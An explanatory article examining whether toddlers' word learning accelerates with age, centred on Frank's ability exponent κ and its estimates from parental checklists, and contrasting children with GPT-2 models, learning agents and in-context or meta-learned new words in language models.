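The child's vocabulary grows faster and faster, although she learns the same amount each time she hears a word. Real words probably follow a similar pattern, because a word is very easy to learn only if it is common, simple to say and clear in meaning, and few words are all three.

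A vocabulary spurt is therefore weak evidence that a child has become better at learning words. To find out whether she has, researchers have to estimate how much each time she hears a word contributes to learning it at different ages.

### Frank's equation for ability

Frank used checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents had completed at least three checklists for each child, marking the words the child said. Frank's model gives every word a difficulty δ and every child an ability θ, and the probability that the child says the word is

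P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The child's ability at an age of *t* months is

θ(*t*) = ξ + κ log(*t*/18) + log *H*

Here ξ is the child's basic efficiency and *H* is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank sets at 365. The exponent κ describes how steeply ability rises with age.

In the equations, the odds of saying a word are proportional to *t* raised to the power κ. Frank assumes that children hear speech at a constant rate, so age also stands for experience. If κ is 1, each hearing adds the same amount to the odds, so twice the experience doubles them. If κ is larger, later hearings add more than earlier ones.

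Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months, so the odds are 1 to 9. By 24 months, her age has increased by a factor of 4/3. With κ = 1, the odds also increase by 4/3, and her chance is only 13%. With κ = 12, they increase by a factor of about 32, and her chance is 78%.

Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five sets of data, and the fitted model put κ above 1 for 99.5% of children. The estimates hardly changed when he used only part of the checklist. When he fixed κ at 1, the model fit the checklist data much worse, implying that children learn some of the listed words at five months and others at 21 years.

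He also tested whether acceleration helps to predict a child's next checklist, using data from 371 Norwegian children with at least six checklists each. For 92% of the children, a model with a single κ shared by all of them predicted the next checklist from five earlier ones better than a model with κ fixed at 1. Giving each child a separate κ did not improve the predictions further.

### How many hearings a later word needs

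To see what such an exponent implies, imagine a child who first says "ball" at 18 months, after hearing it 100 times a month, or 1,800 times in all. Other words are just as hard to learn but less common, so she learns them later. If κ is 1, she needs 1,800 hearings of every word. Otherwise, the number of hearings for a word learned at age *t* is

hearings = 1,800 × (18/*t*)^(κ − 1)

| Age when she learns the word | Hearings needed if κ = 1 | Hearings needed if κ = 12 |
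|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 24 months | 1,800 | 76 |
| 30 months | 1,800 | 7 |
| 36 months | 1,800 | 1 |

Real words also differ in how hard they are to understand and pronounce, so their numbers won't follow this table exactly. Frank combined children's ages of acquisition with word frequencies in speech to children, and found that the number of times children heard a word before learning it fell steeply with age for nouns, verbs and function words. He contrasts a toddler who has heard "book" thousands of times before saying it with a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo and says it the next day.

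Frank suggests two kinds of explanation. One is that children's memory and attention mature and they get faster at recognizing words, a speedup Frank and colleagues had already found. The other is that children learn how to learn words, for example by using grammar or the names they already know. A change in the amount of speech is an unlikely cause, because the number of words children heard per hour changed little with age in four collections of recordings.

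### No acceleration in GPT-2

For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on transcripts of speech to children. In one analysis, he tracked models as they trained on the full 24 million words. In the other, he trained 180 separate models on between half a million and 24 million words each, so that more training also meant more new material.

Like Chang and Bergen, Frank fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's surprisal. He used the curve's steepness, measured against the logarithm of the amount of training data, as the model's κ. Across 609 words from the CDI, the median was 1.16 in the first analysis, and half the words fell between 0.93 and 1.46. The second analysis showed no acceleration either. Frank found similar values in Chang and Bergen's published results for four kinds of network, so the result isn't limited to GPT-2 or to speech to children.

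He also measured how much the models gained from extra data. Their average surprisal followed the formula

loss = *E* + *B*/*D*^β

where *D* is the number of words of training data, *E* is the surprisal that no amount of data would remove, and *B* and β are constants. With β at about 0.32, each doubling of the data removes about 20% of the surprisal that can still be removed. Any formula of this type has constant proportional returns, so the conclusion depends on how well it fits. It fitted the models' results almost perfectly. The children's returns, which Frank calculated from the probability that they said each word, rose with experience.

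### What the exponent measures

Children very likely become more efficient at learning words, but the gap between 12 and 1 may exaggerate how much their learning differs from a model's.

Part of the gap may come from using parents' reports of which words children say. A one-year-old may understand "book" after 200 hearings and go on to hear it a thousand more times before she can say it. Frank acknowledges that the checklists partly measure the ability to talk. Counting hearings only from eight months would also lower a κ of 12 at 18 months to about 6.7, still well above 1.

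A more fundamental problem is that κ has the meaning Frank gives it only if the odds of saying a word rise in proportion to the evidence, which they don't in the bucket picture. Suppose a child says a word after exactly 57 useful hearings, which occur at random but at a steady average rate. Her chance of having learned the word stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly, because the random gaps between hearings largely average out. Frank's formula would describe this rise with a κ of about 12, even though every useful hearing contributed the same amount.

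The fall in the number of times children hear a word before saying it is better evidence of acceleration, because it depends on when they say each word and how common the word is, and much less on the shape of the curve. But the delay in learning to talk affects this evidence too. Very common words may also be repeated many times in the same routine, with each repetition teaching the child little.

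The comparison with models has a similar weakness, because the two curves measure different things. The children's curve shows the share of children who say a word, which each child either does or doesn't do, while the models' curve shows surprisal, which falls gradually. If a network counted as knowing a word once it gave that word a probability above a fixed level, its progress could look much more sudden. Frank also applied the models' curve-fitting method to the children's data in place of his own, and the median values for children were between 6.3 and 10.2, still far above the models' 1.16. This rules out the fitting method as the main explanation for the difference.

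Frank notes that his evidence comes from fitting statistical models, not from an experiment. Researchers could test acceleration more directly by teaching 18- and 30-month-olds the same invented words, letting both groups hear each word the same number of times, and checking a week later what each group remembers. If they tested comprehension, differences in pronunciation would matter less.

### Why the First 1,000 Days agents kept pace with children

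McMurray showed that total vocabulary can grow faster and faster even when the amount each hearing adds stays the same. So although the vocabularies of Raviv and colleagues' learning agents grew about as fast as the children's, which seems to contradict Frank's result, the agents didn't necessarily have accelerating returns.

The agents' scoring rule also makes learning look sudden. It requires 15 correct predictions, which would produce a κ of about 6 on Frank's scale even if an agent's chance of predicting a word never changed.

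Two of the settings further accelerate vocabulary growth. The researchers held back the decoder's learning early in training, so later speech has a larger effect on it, much like the bigger drops in Frank's account. But they built this change into the training, so it did not emerge from learning. The agent also hears more speech per day as it gets older, so its experience grows faster than its age, whereas Frank assumed that children's daily input stays constant.

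Replay alone is a less likely explanation, because Frank's GPT-2 models also went through their data many times and showed no acceleration. But the agents' nightly replay mixed old words with new ones, and Frank's models did not learn on such a schedule.

The two studies also tested different abilities. Raviv and colleagues compared how well models predicted a word's sound with parents' reports of what children understood, while Frank compared how well models predicted written words with reports of what children said. The results are compatible if much of the agents' steep growth came from their scoring and learning schedule. Training the agents with a constant learning rate and measuring the surprisal of each word would test this.

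### Learning a new word from a few examples

A two-year-old can often work out which object a new word refers to after hearing it once, but remembering the word is harder. In late 2026, psychologists at the University of East Anglia reported that the 166 children they tested, aged 15 to 27 months, hardly remembered a new word they had heard only once. Children who recognized familiar words faster also learned new ones more easily.

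A large language model can use a new word as soon as someone explains it in a prompt. This is called in-context learning. The explanation becomes part of the model's input, so attention can carry information from it to later parts of the text. The model's weights don't change, so it can't use the word in the next conversation unless the explanation is included there too.

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could already use an invented word after being given its definition. Given that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, it wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing "farduddles". A few such demonstrations don't show how reliable the ability is. In 2023, Julian Eisenschlos and colleagues tested it more strictly by replacing the key word in pronoun puzzles with an invented word and supplying its definition. Models of that time did much worse on these puzzles than on the originals.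 In an experiment by Tür and colleagues, more recent models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, could extend an invented name from one picture to others, though they often applied it too broadly.

Small models trained on family transcripts showed no sign of this ability. One of Feng and colleagues' tests defines an invented word as a kind of familiar thing. Given that a "wug" is a robin, for example, a model should assign a higher probability to a wug flying than to a wug having fur. The best model trained on all 20 families scored only 50.9%, where guessing gives 50%. It may have failed because it had learned too little about familiar things such as robins, rather than because it couldn't use the new word.

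Training designed for this ability can produce it from much less data. In 2025, Wentao Wang and colleagues trained models on groups of sentences that shared a word, such as "ball", which they replaced with a placeholder. The model had to use the earlier sentences in a group to predict the later ones. The next group used the same placeholder for a different word, so the model had to learn to work out the meaning from the examples in each group instead of storing one meaning for the placeholder. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

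The models were trained on sets of sentences with the same word blanked out, using about as much child-directed language as a child hears. They became about as good at using new words as a large model trained on vastly more text. This shows that ordinary next-word training is an inefficient way to acquire the skill. It doesn't show that children acquire it the way these models did, since children aren't given such sets of sentences.

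The skill is also temporary by design, because the placeholder has no fixed meaning. To learn a word permanently, the network needs further training that changes its weights. Some chatbots instead save notes and insert them into later conversations, so the word is available again without any change to the network.

Frank's κ measures learning that lasts beyond a single text. A model could use "farduddle" perfectly after one explanation and still have a κ of 1, because reading the explanation doesn't change the network's weights. A child who hears "ibex" at the zoo and still knows it a month later has both understood the word and stored it.
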